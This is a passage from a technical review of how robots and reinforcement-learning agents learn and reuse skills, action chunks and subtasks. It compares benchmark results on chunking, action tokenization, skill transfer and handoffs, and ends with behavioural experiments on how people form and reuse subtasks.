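Robotics has since moved towards a simpler version of the same idea, the action chunk. A policy predicts its next several actions at once and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Each chunk is a short macro-action that the policy generates as it runs, so it doesn't need to learn a library of skills first.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning with a method called Q-chunking. The agent first learns from recordings and then practises. It considers chunks of five actions that resemble the recorded behaviour, estimates the value of each chunk and favours the best. Estimating the value of whole chunks also moves reward information back five steps at a time.

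The table shows final success rates over 25 simulated manipulation tasks. The middle column is for agents that use rewards from several steps at a time but still choose single actions.

| Underlying method | Single actions | Single actions, multi-step rewards | Chunks of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| RLPD | 67% | – | 61% |

The gains were largest on the hardest group of tasks, which involve rearranging four cubes. Chunks raised FQL's success on these tasks from 3% to 77%, while multi-step rewards alone raised it to 36%. Across all tasks, multi-step rewards alone did not help, so faster learning from rewards cannot account for most of the improvement.

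The exception is RLPD, which has no rule keeping its actions close to the recorded behaviour. Chunks made its performance slightly worse, as one would expect if most five-step sequences are useless.

Chunks can be too short or too long, like SPiRL's pieces. On the three-cube tasks, performance improved as chunks lengthened to ten. Agents with chunks of 25 learned faster at first but ended up worse, and those with chunks of 50 never succeeded. Li, Zhou and Levine suspect that long chunks make agents react too slowly or are too hard to predict.

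This was a less demanding test of transfer than SPiRL's, because the recordings included rewards for the task the agent would later practise. The researchers suggested choosing chunk boundaries automatically as a natural next step. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have since made chunking adaptive. Boundaries chosen for their value to the agent could still differ from the demonstrator's.

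### Persistence and useless actions

A simple calculation shows how persistence can help without any match. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a door ten steps away at each end. The demonstrators passed this way equally often in both directions, so an agent that imitates them one step at a time chooses left or right at random at every step. On average, it takes 100 steps to reach a door. If it commits to a direction for h steps at a time, the average becomes

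average number of steps = 10² / h

when h divides evenly into ten. Chunks of five bring it down to 20 steps and chunks of ten to 10. Where the demonstrators were going does not enter into it.

Exploration in the real experiments looked similar. An agent that sampled skills from SPiRL's prior went through doorways and along corridors, while one that chose skills at random often ran into walls. Early in training on a cube task, a single-action agent kept pausing as it lowered its gripper, while the agent with Q-chunking paused less and covered more space. DDO's partly formed skills, which moved towards objects but stopped at odd places, probably helped for the same reason.

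Persistence is a less convincing explanation when a robot only imitates demonstrations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with a delayed policy, which does not commit to a plan but chooses a new action at every step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated household tasks, the delayed policy succeeded 94.0% of the time, against 89.2% with chunks and 68.9% for a policy that used the current observation.

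The old observation helps partly because people pause. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators reached the handle, waited several steps and then began to pull. A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long the pause has lasted, whereas a delayed policy or a chunk can reproduce it. The pause falls between two movements, which is a plausible place for a subtask boundary, but the policy gets past it without representing a boundary.

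Acting on old observations also limits how errors build up, because the robot had strayed less from familiar states when it made them. Under certain smoothness assumptions, Lazzati and colleagues prove that a single-step policy's small error can grow by a factor on the order of 2^H over H steps. Looking back k steps, with either chunks or a delay, limits the factor to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For a 20-step task and k = 5, that is about 1,300 instead of about a million. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) had already attributed this kind of benefit to the stability of the physical system.

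A delay did not always match the success of chunks. On a task of hanging up a tool, single actions succeeded 28.0% of the time, the best delayed policy 51.6% and chunks 75.2%. Varying the delay at random raised success to 71.8%. The researchers conclude that a chunking policy behaves like a group of predictors that use observations of different ages and are more accurate together than one alone. So even a large gain from chunks can come partly from a statistical effect unrelated to subtasks.

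### Action tokens and smooth motion

Some robot policies generate movements the way language models generate text, one token at a time. The older method made tokens by rounding each joint's command at each moment to one of 256 values. At 50 commands a second, neighbouring tokens are nearly identical, so a model can score well in training by copying the previous one.

*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) compresses the movement first. It describes each joint's motion over one second of commands as a sum of slow and fast waves, as JPEG does with images. Rounding removes the waves that contribute little. Byte-pair encoding, a method from language modelling, then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. One second of folding a shirt with two arms shrinks from 700 tokens to 53.

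Policies learned to fold shirts and clear tables with FAST, but made no progress on either task with the older tokens. A general-purpose policy using FAST needed a fifth of the computing time in training to match one that generates movements without tokens. Pertsch and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently effective compression should speed up training. Their conclusion fits Xu and colleagues' finding that even random labels kept more than half of the gain from compressing an agent's behaviour.

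Unlike a skill, a FAST token has no start and end to compare with a demonstrator's boundaries. Tokens for the slow waves shape the whole second of movement, and those for the fast waves add detail to it. Using these tokens still produces a large gain, although in learning to imitate rather than in learning a new task by trial and error.

Later tokenizers have mostly changed how the compression works. For example, *FASTer* (2025) replaces the fixed waves with a learned code. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes a range of such methods, including X-Tokenizer, which also uses a vision-language model to learn what the movements mean. Meaning may therefore contribute to a good token, but FAST did well without it.

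### Which skills survive a change of setting

If skills that don't match the intended subtasks transfer so often, a more demanding test might change the setting as well as the task. Abbasfar and colleagues designed their method for such changes. They argue that a skill for moving a kettle should not depend on whether the microwave door is open, and that a robot in a maze only needs to be able to move in four directions, whatever the layout.

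The method learns a map of states in which the same sequence of actions leads in roughly the same direction wherever it starts. It then trains each skill to keep moving in one direction on this map. Each skill receives as input only the features of the state that affect what its actions do, such as the robot's posture, which makes it less likely to memorise the walls. "Bisimulation" in the title refers to this grouping of states that behave alike.

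In the ten settings with new layouts, agents with these skills succeeded 83% of the time on average. The figure was 52% for HILP, a method whose skills spread out over the training maze, and 44% for OPAL. But OPAL's skills did better for the four-legged robot when the recordings were good.

One experiment compared new tasks in the old maze with tasks in new mazes:

| Skills | New tasks, same maze | New mazes |
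|---|---|---|
| HILP | 71.7% | 44.9% |
| Abbasfar and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 83.9% |

In the old maze, the difference between the two was within the margins of error. Only changing the layout showed that HILP's skills depended on where the walls had been. A downstream task that keeps the old surroundings can therefore fail to reveal this kind of dependence, which a test of goal match should find.

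But the skills that passed the harder test did not match the demonstrator's subtasks either. The recordings show an agent travelling to particular places, whereas the skills that transferred best were general patterns of movement. A pattern like "keep going north" still makes sense in a new setting, where a goal like "reach the north-east room" may not.

In *BooST*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) learned skills from 76,000 recordings of one robot arm and then taught policies simulated tasks with new scenes and a different way of controlling the arm. They compared skills based only on motion, skills based only on meaning (as judged from images or language) and their own method, which combines the two. The table gives success rates after ten demonstrations of each task.

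| Skills | 90 varied tasks | Tasks with different goals | Tasks with different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Diffusion Policy) | 24% | 41% | 20% |
| Motion only (VQ-BeT) | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Meaning only (EXTRACT) | 14% | 4% | 51% |
| Both (BooST) | 70% | 68% | 80% |

EXTRACT did fairly well on the simpler tasks with different objects and badly on tasks that required varied movements. Lee and colleagues explain that its skills capture what changed in the image but not the motion that produced the change. Skills based only on motion were, on the whole, no better than having no skills. Because skills that didn't match the subtasks often failed to produce a gain in this test, a success would have been stronger evidence of a match than in the mazes.

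However, the test put motion-only skills at an unusual disadvantage. The recordings contained joint speeds, while the new tasks required commands for the gripper's position, so the old motions could not carry over directly. Another meaning-only method, LISA, scored zero on everything, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

BooST's ablation suggests that motion and meaning both matter. On the tasks with different objects, success fell from 78% to 67% without the part that encodes motion, and to 55% without the part that uses the instruction to decide where in the image to look. The second change also removed a pretrained image model, so the drop to 55% overstates the value of meaning alone.

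This is some evidence that information about goals helps when the scene or the controls change. It isn't evidence that finding subtask boundaries helps, because BooST also cuts recordings into fixed-length pieces. Its instructions describe whole tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, so its skills may not match the demonstrator's intended subtasks.

### Usefulness as the only standard

These results encourage the view that it is pointless to ask whether skills match the "true" subtasks. Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon made the general case in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012), which is about sorting data into groups that nobody has defined in advance. They argued that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user wanted it and how they will use it, and that searching for an algorithm that is best for every purpose is hopeless.

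Segmentation is a similar problem because it groups moments of a recording into skills. A physiotherapist might divide a recording of someone making tea by muscle movements, a cook by ingredients, and a robot engineer into chunks of five actions. On this view, none of them has found the real structure, and the engineer's chunks are good if they help a robot learn to make coffee. The view has some support, since people disagree about where an action begins and ends.

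The view is a good guide to choosing skills for an agent, but skills can be useful for more than fast learning. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon themselves argue that the standard depends on the use, and a person who has to direct, correct or predict a robot uses its skills differently than a high-level policy does.

A person may be able to direct a robot using skills that don't match the demonstrator's subtasks. Abbasfar and colleagues assigned four of their skills to the arrow keys, and a person used them to steer the four-legged robot through an unfamiliar maze. This was a single demonstration with no success rate, but it makes sense that it worked, since each key had much the same effect everywhere. HILP's skills behave differently from place to place, so they would be much harder to steer with.

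People can also correct a robot whose tokens have no meaning to them. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) let users steer a policy that uses FAST. When a user presses a key for one of six directions, the system converts the direction into tokens and inserts the first few into the robot's next movement, and the policy fills in the rest. With help from seven users, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% for putting a banana in a drawer and closing the drawer, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects.

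In another test, the robot always picked up the wrong object when told to fetch a green cube. A person's steering corrected this every time, although the person supplied fewer than a quarter of the tokens. The robot could handle the movement while the person supplied the goal, but only because the person was watching and could step in.

A match between the skill's goal and the person's matters most when the person has to predict what the robot will do. Someone who starts the skill "boil the water" and leaves the room needs to know whether the robot will wait for the water to boil or stop after three minutes. A person who thinks that one of CompILE's codes means "pick up the heart" will get the wrong object if the heart is somewhere else. An accurate label, "go to the upper right", would prevent this mistake even without a match. The person needs to know the skill's real goal, which is easier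 if they would have had that goal themselves.

Sometimes what is useful depends on what the demonstrator intended. Suppose a cook filling a kettle stops halfway to answer the phone and wants a robot to take over. A robot with good chunks can continue the movement smoothly, but it can only help if it knows how much water the cook wanted. Even if the same chunks had helped it learn to make coffee faster, that would not show that it knows the amount.

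## Experiments with subtasks chosen by people

Skills that match nobody's subtasks often produce a gain, at least on easy tests. The strength of a gain as evidence also depends on how often matching skills produce one, a probability the earlier Bayesian example set at 0.9. One way to check that figure is to let people choose the subtasks, turn each subtask into a skill, and see whether the skills help.

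### New buttons for Taxi and Pac-Man

Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz (2011), in *Learning Options through Human Interaction*, gave each of ten volunteers one of two simple games. In Taxi, the player drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them off at a given destination. In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time.

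At first, each button performed a primitive action, such as moving one cell. Once the volunteers knew the controls, the researchers asked them to propose new buttons that would make winning "easier and faster", up to three for Taxi and up to four for Pac-Man. Everyone who played Pac-Man proposed buttons for going to the closest food, avoiding a ghost and going to the nearest power pellet. The Taxi players agreed less about how to divide the task, even though the game is small. While 60% proposed "go to passenger and pickup", 40% wanted separate buttons for driving to the passenger and picking them up.

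Six of the volunteers then taught the computer a set of buttons, two for Taxi and three for Pac-Man, that most of the other four had proposed. Teaching a button had three steps:

1. The volunteer answered yes-or-no questions about what the button depends on, such as the passenger's location.
2. The volunteer demonstrated the button from random starting positions, using only primitive actions.
3. The program learned from these demonstrations when the option may start, what it does and when it stops. It asked for more demonstrations until the learned option was accurate enough.

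Accuracy became acceptable after about 40 demonstrations, and the teaching took at most 15 to 20 minutes on average.

For comparison, the researchers used an automatic method that finds bottlenecks and builds an option to reach each one. Bottlenecks are the states that an agent visits most often across a set of related tasks. In Taxi, the method produced nine options: four for picking up a passenger at each possible place, four for dropping one off, and one for driving to the centre of the grid. A planning algorithm then computed how to play with each set of actions.

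| Game | Actions | Planning time (seconds) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Primitive actions | 17.45 | −2.294 |
| Taxi | Human options | 10.45 | −4.294 |
| Taxi | Automatic options | 25.75 | −4.311 |
| Pac-Man | Primitive actions | 600 | 1,890 |
| Pac-Man | Human options | 60.45 | 1,790 |
| Pac-Man | Automatic options | 120.47 | 1,442 |

The human options cut planning time by 40% in Taxi and by 90% in Pac-Man, but the final result was worse in both games. Each step in Taxi loses a point, so the taxi wasted about two steps per trip, and Pac-Man's score fell by about 5%. Whether these skills helped therefore depends on whether one measures planning time or the final score.

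The test was also fairly easy. The agent played the same game the volunteers had demonstrated, with the passenger or the ghosts in different places, so it did not have to combine the skills for a new purpose.

Subramanian and colleagues blame the lower scores on the planner's imperfect model of what each option does. The human options also left some situations uncovered. Only 40% of the Pac-Man players had asked for a button to eat ghosts, so the agent had no option for the period after a power pellet, when eating ghosts earns points. The researchers suggest that the players cared more about surviving than about points. If so, the players chose subtasks that suited their own goal, which differed slightly from the agent's. The same could happen with any demonstrator whose priorities differ from the reward in the downstream task.

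The Pac-Man options also rarely ran to completion. An agent heading for food has to break off when a ghost comes near, and "avoid ghost" has no obvious end. The researchers propose treating such options as modules that all run at once and compete for control. This is closer to how the cooks in the HD-EPIC recordings interleaved their steps than to running skills one after another.

### Why the human options did better

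The researchers asked the volunteers for buttons that would make winning easier, not how they divided the game in their own minds. A player might think of steering around a wall as a separate part of the trip and still not use one of three buttons for it. The experiment therefore tested subtasks that people had already selected for usefulness, and its results probably overstate how well intended subtasks work in general.

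The human options were also fewer and more general. "Go to passenger and pickup" replaces four automatic options, one for each place where a passenger might wait. According to the learning-difficulty formula described earlier, every extra option makes planning harder, whether it was chosen by a person or automatically.

This second difference may explain most of the result in Taxi. Eight of the nine automatic options end with a pickup or a drop-off, as the volunteers' two buttons do, and the two sets earned almost the same reward. But planning with the human options was faster than planning with no options, while planning with the automatic ones was slower. It took two and a half times as long as with the human options. (The article's text says that automatic options were faster than primitive actions, but its own figures show the reverse for Taxi.)

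The volunteers' answers about what each button depends on probably account for the difference, because the program could tell from them that one skill would work in all four places. The automatic method didn't have this information. It would be fairer to compare planning times after giving the automatic method the same answers and letting it merge its four pickup options into one. In Pac-Man, the human options also earned a much higher score than the automatic ones, so people may have chosen better subtasks as well as more general ones.

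### Doorways that slow learning

Sensible subtasks can also make learning slower than it would be without skills. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent starts in the upper left room and earns a reward only for reaching a cell near the lower right corner. A person crossing such a building would naturally treat reaching a doorway as a subtask. The researchers gave the agent a perfect option for reaching each of the four doorways, in addition to its four basic moves.

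With these options available everywhere from the start, the agent learned more slowly than an agent with only the basic moves. Until it first finds the reward, the agent acts at random, and every option it picks takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. An agent that chooses at random among four moves and four options picks five moves in a row only one time in 32, and those moves also have to go the right way. The agent therefore usually returns to a doorway before it can reach the goal.

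The same four options helped when the researchers restricted their use. In one version, the agent received them only after 20 episodes, when it already had some idea of where the reward was. In another, it had them from the start but could not use them in the room with the goal. Both agents learned faster than the agent with only basic moves. The subgoals were correct in every version, so any gain depended on when and where the agent could use them.

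A third approach replaced the basic moves with doorway options until the agent reached the last room, where it could use only basic moves. The agent learned very quickly because it had to make decisions in about 28 cells and doorways instead of 104. But to set this up, the researchers had to know which room held the goal. If the agent had only the doorway options everywhere, it could never stop at a goal in the corner of a room.

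How an agent explores can even remove the effect of skills. Some agents start with an optimistic estimate of every action's value, so they keep trying each action until they learn that it is worse. Jong and colleagues found that such agents learned at the same rate with or without options, even when one option led straight to the goal. They still had to try every inferior action in every cell before settling on the good one.

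In one of their experiments, the doorways did not explain the agent's gain, although they were exactly the subgoals a person would choose. Many programs that find subgoals learn how to reach them by replaying stored experience, which speeds up learning by itself. When the researchers introduced the doorway options in this way, after 20 episodes, the agent improved markedly, but another agent that replayed the same amount of experience without creating any options improved just as much.

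Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically Organized Behavior and Its Neural Foundations*, used simulations to argue that in people and animals, too, helpful subgoals speed up learning and unhelpful ones slow it down. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, gave a mathematical account of which division into subtasks is best for a given set of tasks. On such an account, a demonstrator who expects different tasks from the ones the agent will face may divide the work sensibly and still leave the agent with unhelpful skills.

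### Where one skill ends and the next can start

In grid worlds, a skill that reaches a doorway leaves the agent in exactly one state, but a robot that has "picked up the cup" could be holding it in many ways, some of which make the next subtask impossible. People rarely notice this because they adjust their grip without thinking. As a result, the subtasks they choose can have loosely defined endpoints from which a learned controller cannot begin the next subtask.

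In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut human-operated demonstrations of simulated housework into skills with ordinary names, such as "pick up from" and "open door", and trained policies to perform them. Starting from states taken from the demonstrations, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 attempts and opened doors in 7 of 7. Across all the skills tested, it succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, or about 87%.

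The researchers then had a language-model agent call the same skills in sequence to do ten household tasks. The robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps and almost never finished a task. Small failure rates adding up over long plans can't fully explain this result. A robot that succeeded at each step 87% of the time and stopped at its first failure would still have completed roughly 45% of the average plan, and the real robot could retry. The comparison is rough, because the samples were small and the scoring gave no credit for alternative plans, but it suggests that the skills became much less reliable when each started where the previous one had ended.

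A skill could do what its name described and still make the next skill harder. The robot could finish moving to a can as soon as the can was in view, even if it was still out of reach, and opening a door could hide the next object from the camera. When Rui and colleagues required the robot to get within arm's reach before moving on, it completed a radio task that it had failed before, but most failures remained, usually because the next skill could not handle the messy state in which it began.

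A study of robot hands shows the same problem with almost nothing else varying. In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained nine policies to grasp a block, each with a different combination of fingers and hand position. All nine grasped it well, with an average success rate of 94.67%. The robot then had to keep hold of the block while using its free fingers for a second subtask, such as pressing a button or pulling open a drawer. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that success on the second subtask ranged from 0% to 78% depending on the grasp.

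All nine policies have the same goal, to grasp the block, and stop when they have it. A person who named the subtask "pick up the block" would accept any of them, because that description doesn't specify which grasp to use. Neither boundary match nor goal match distinguishes the grasp that leads to success from the grasp that makes the second subtask impossible.

Some of the loss comes from the switch between controllers. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid robot rearranges boxes, and most of its failures on long tasks occurred around the time it started placing a box. Blending the outgoing and incoming controllers over ten steps, instead of switching abruptly, improved performance without changing the trained policies, but it didn't close the whole gap between single skills and long tasks. *SkillWeave* (2026) reports a similar comparison on three tasks, including preparing a kettle. The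 robot completed 5% of its attempts on average when it ran its subtask policies one after another, and 27% when it used the same policies with steering between the subtasks.

### Moving the boundaries to suit the controller

If people's stopping points are awkward for a robot, researchers can keep the subtasks but move the boundaries. Fang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), where a language-model agent plans and a learned policy handles physical contact. They trained the policy only on short segments around each contact, such as grasping a stapler, with the gripper starting from many positions near the object. They also gave the agent rules for handing over control. Before a grasp, for example, the agent moves the gripper to 8 to 12 centimetres above the grasp point.

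The policy becomes reliable at a point ten centimetres above the stapler, and dividing the task there worked well, though a person would hardly call reaching that point a subtask. The table shows success rates over 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes.

| Policy | Earlier handoff method | New handoff rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole tasks | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Trained on contact segments | 93.0% | 98.4% |

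The new rules raised success by 14 percentage points with the policy unchanged. Part of this may come from rules unrelated to the boundary's position, such as checking the result after each call. The new policy's larger gain also reflects extra training data with varied starting positions. But the measurements support the idea that where the handoff happens matters. When the agent in the earlier system corrected the arm and called the policy again, the gripper was on average 80 millimetres from anything in the policy's training data, and only 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. With the new system, 91% of first handoffs were within 40 millimetres of the training data.

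Fang and colleagues then retrained the policy on the system's own successful runs. Afterward, the agent could often hand the whole task to the policy at the start, and it needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model with no drop in success. A person would have divided "put the cup on the coaster" into the same subtasks before and after the retraining, but the most useful division depended on what the policy could do at the time.

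*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes neighbouring segments overlap instead of moving the boundaries between them. A language model cuts demonstrations into skills such as opening a drawer, and each skill's training data include the end of the skill before it and the beginning of the one after it. In the tea example, "boil the water" would also learn from the last moments of filling the kettle. The robot can then start a skill from the states that the previous one produces, including states where the previous skill has not quite finished.

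A boundary score that expected a single cut would penalise this overlap, even though it is there to make the skills work better together.

On five long simulated tasks with objects moved beyond their demonstrated positions, this system succeeded in 50% of attempts, against 10% for a policy trained on whole tasks. The main experiments did not remove only the overlap, so they don't show how much it contributed. The system also had several versions of every skill, and a language-model agent chose among them using written notes on where each version should work and how it hands over. When the researchers hid these notes, the agent succeeded only 20% of the time with the same skills, so success also depended on information about when to use them.

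### Sound subtasks, badly executed

A robot can fail at the right subtask because it learned it badly. In another experiment, Jiang, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of learning by supplying the subtask and changing only how the robot learned it. The six tasks included opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Each policy learned from only two demonstrations and then had to work with objects in unfamiliar positions or combinations of positions.

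| How the policy represents the task | Success in unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|
| Standard policy | 29.0% |
| One fixed set of relations between objects | 37.9% |
| Assumptions designed for each task by a language model | 89.6% |

The designed assumptions state what a movement should depend on. For the drawer, for example, the policy described the hand's movements relative to the handle rather than to the room. With 20 demonstrations, all the policies did about equally well in familiar layouts, so a test there would not have shown the difference. The researchers chose the best of four designs after trying them in unfamiliar layouts, but they then tested it on new cases, and even the first design beat the fixed relations by about 20 percentage points.

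All three policies have the same intended subtask, and in familiar layouts they would look much the same. The standard policy's 29% resulted from what it had learned to depend on, the same kind of fault that made the earlier robot policies reach for where an object used to be. By a strict standard, such a policy never had goal match. The division into subtasks was still correct, though an observer who saw only the 29% might conclude that "open the drawer" was the wrong unit.

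Problems with exploration, handoffs and execution all lower the probability that correctly chosen subtasks produce a gain. Suppose that correctly chosen subtasks produce a gain only half the time on the demanding test from the Bayesian example, instead of nine times in ten. A gain would then raise the observer's probability of a match from 0.3 to 0.68, instead of 0.79. A failure would lower it to 0.19, instead of 0.05, making failure much weaker evidence against a match than the earlier table suggests. On the easy test, where skills that don't match succeed six times in ten, the result wouldn't change the observer's probability if matching skills also succeeded six times in ten.

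### Meaningful cuts compared with automatic ones

The robot studies so far mostly changed the policy along with the boundaries, but the comparison in *RDD* kept the lower-level policy fixed. It changed only the segments used to train the planner, which determines what the policy does next. The table gives average success rates on 13 simulated tasks.

| Method of cutting | Success |
|---|---|
| None (planner not trained on these tasks) | 52.6% |
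| Ten pieces of equal length | 71.3% |
| Points where the image changes character | 71.4% |
| Steps identified by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% |
| Pieces similar to the policy's training segments | 74.9% |
| Hand-written expert rule | 75.1% |

The expert rule ends a segment when the gripper opens or closes or when the arm pauses, which often coincides with what a person would call a step. This rule did best, but splitting into ten equal pieces produced more than four fifths of that improvement. Asking Gemini, a general-purpose model, where the robot finishes one step and begins the next is perhaps the closest to asking a person, but it did hardly better than equal pieces. The differences among the methods are small, given that results varied by about 5 percentage points or more from one run to another.

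The differences on some individual tasks were larger than the difference between the averages. The expert rule did much better than equal pieces at taking meat off a grill (94.4% against 76.4%) but worse at putting an object in a drawer (91.2% against 98.0%). The rule's small overall lead may only reflect which segments the policy was trained on. The planner also trained on demonstrations of the test tasks, so the experiment measures how well the segments support familiar tasks and is weaker evidence about new ones.

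### When meaningful subtasks transfer better

Some results favour skills that people would recognise. In *ManiUnit*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) divided long household activities into subtasks with written instructions. In a study of two such activities, training on the separate subtasks made individual manipulations more reliable. A planner that combined the resulting skills with a policy for the whole task also completed the full activity more often.

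*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) compared recognisable skills with skills an agent develops on its own. Simulated walking and hopping robots practised without a task while a labeller sorted short clips of their behaviour into categories such as running, or marked them as irrelevant. The robots received extra reward for behaviour that fitted a relevant category. After further training, these robots usually did better on new tasks than robots whose skills developed without labels.

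The labeller in these experiments was a program, and the categories it treated as relevant were the downstream tasks. For example, a robot that had practised running because of the labels was later tested on running. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that it helps to practise what the test requires. In a smaller experiment with real people, the researchers themselves supplied 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the skills were much the same as with simulated labels. That experiment used a simple navigation world, and the labels still overlapped with the goals.

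In *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity in meaning predicts transfer. Their four-legged robots, working alone or in teams, learned 14 tasks in turn, each of which involved pushing an object to a target. For every new task, a model wrote a short description, and the robots began with the stored skill with the most similar description. They ended with an average success rate of 95.6%, compared with 89.2% when they learned every skill from scratch.

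This gain might come from starting with any earlier skill, since the researchers did not test starting from a random one. Choosing skills at random after training lowered success to 73.4%, but that only shows that a robot needs a skill suited to its task. One task gives more direct evidence. When three robots had to push a triangular block over rough ground, the three skills most similar in meaning worked better on average than the rest, without further training. But the second-best skill, which came from two robots pushing a triangular block over flat ground, was not among those three, so similarity in meaning missed some of what mattered physically.

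Xu, Shang and Ferrara give another, practical reason why subtasks with recognisable goals should help. Suppose a robot needs ten attempts on average to get one subtask right, and a task has four subtasks. If the robot can only tell whether the whole task succeeded, it needs about 10⁴, or 10,000, attempts to get all four right in a row by luck. If it can practise each subtask separately, it needs about 4 × 10, or 40. Their system explores in this way and remembers what state each subtask must leave for the next. On a set of very long household tasks, it improved on the best earlier success rate by 37.7%.

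To practise subtasks separately, a robot must be able to tell when it has finished each one. This is easy for "open the drawer", because someone can look at the drawer, but very hard for a subtask that ends halfway through a reach. People tend to think in subtasks that end with a visible result, which suit this kind of learning. An automatic method that looked for visible results would have the same advantage, even if it divided the task at points the demonstrator did not intend.

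## Behavioural experiments on how people form and reuse subtasks

Psychologists have no list of the subtasks a person uses, so they too infer them from transfer. They usually test both whether practice on one task helps with another and whether it leads to predictable mistakes. Suppose someone has made tea so often that boiling the water and pouring it straight away have become a single subtask. They should be quick with any new recipe that uses boiling water at once, but they should tend to pour too soon when a recipe says to let the water cool first.

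*Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans* (Xia and Collins, 2021) used this approach to test whether people learn and reuse options. *Mathematical Modeling of Human Learning and Decision Making* (Xia, 2021) gives the full results of the four experiments.

### A task with old and new combinations

The first experiment had 34 students, and the researchers analysed data from the 25 who finished and learned the task. On each trial, a student saw a circle or a square and had to find out which of four keys was correct. The correct key brought up a diamond or a triangle, which had its own correct key and earned a point. The correct key for the second shape depended on what the first shape had been, so it helped to treat the two steps as a unit.

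The students completed eight blocks of 60 trials. The rules changed between blocks without warning, but blocks 1, 3 and 5 shared one set of rules and blocks 2, 4 and 6 shared another. Xia compares the two sets to breakfast and lunch. At breakfast, the circle means potatoes, which are cut and then roasted, and the square means eggs. At lunch, the circle means carrots and the square means a sandwich. Each dish is a two-step option, and each meal is a rule for choosing between dishes.

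The last two blocks tested what the students had learned:

| Block | Rules | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Potatoes from breakfast, sandwich from lunch | Old meals should hurt | Old dishes should help |
| 8 | Breakfast's first steps, all-new second steps | Old meals should help | Old dishes should hurt |

In block 7, a student who had learned whole meals would start on the potatoes and then wrongly expect eggs. In block 8, the same student would cut the potatoes correctly and then roast them, although the new rule might be to fry them.

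### Where old subtasks helped and hurt

For the first ten trials of each block, the researchers counted how many keys the students pressed before finding the right one. At the first step, the students needed more presses in block 7 than in blocks 5 and 6 (p = 0.006, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the blocks were equally hard). In block 8, they did as well as before (p = 0.81).

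The second step showed nearly the opposite pattern. The students did much worse in block 8 than in blocks 5 and 6 (p < 0.0001), but only slightly worse in block 7, where the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The students had no experience of the new rules when they made their first press at each second step, so that press shows what they carried over. They had learned that the second key was never the same as the first, so a guess would be right one time in three. They did better than that in block 7 and worse in block 8 (p = 0.004). Guessing alone would not put them reliably below chance, so in block 8 they must have been carrying over something that was now wrong.

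Faster learning alone would have been much weaker evidence. The students had already improved between blocks 1 and 2, even though block 2 had new rules, presumably because they were getting used to the game. General practice can't explain why they then got worse at one step but stayed good at the other, or why the pattern reversed in the next block.

A precise pattern can be strong evidence even if it is hard to produce. Suppose people with the predicted subtasks show the whole pattern only half the time, because some are distracted or forget the rules, and people without those subtasks show it one time in fifty. The likelihood ratio is then 25, and seeing the pattern raises an observer's probability from 0.3 to 0.91. In the earlier Bayesian example, a simple gain on the easy test raised it only to 0.39, although matching skills produced that gain nine times in ten.

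The pattern was only partly replicated online, where 116 people finished the experiment and the researchers analysed data from 55 of them. The help and harm at the second step appeared again, but the harm at the first step of block 7 did not (p = 0.77). Xia suggests that online participants put little effort into the first step because it earned no points. Most of the excluded participants had failed to learn that step, so the results describe people who learned the structure well enough to reuse it.

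### Ruling out simpler explanations

The researchers simulated four models of a learner to see which could reproduce the students' behaviour.

| Model | What it carries into a new block | How it compared with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first shape at the second step | Nothing | Could not learn the second step |
| Remembers the first shape | Nothing | Learned, but showed no help or harm |
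| Learns rules for each step separately | One-step rules | Showed the right help and harm, but the wrong mistakes |
| Learns options | Two-step units | Showed the right help, harm and mistakes |

The number of key presses could not separate the last two models, so the researchers looked at which wrong keys the students pressed. Suppose the diamond after the circle now needs key 2. Key 1 was correct for the circle, key 4 was correct for this diamond under the old option, and key 3 was correct for neither. Students who ran the old option from start to finish would press key 4 more often than key 3, while a model that learns each step separately predicts no such preference. The students did press key 4 more often (p = 0.02). The online participants showed the same preference more clearly (p < 0.0001), and so did a new group of 26 students who went straight to the all-new second steps (p = 0.004).

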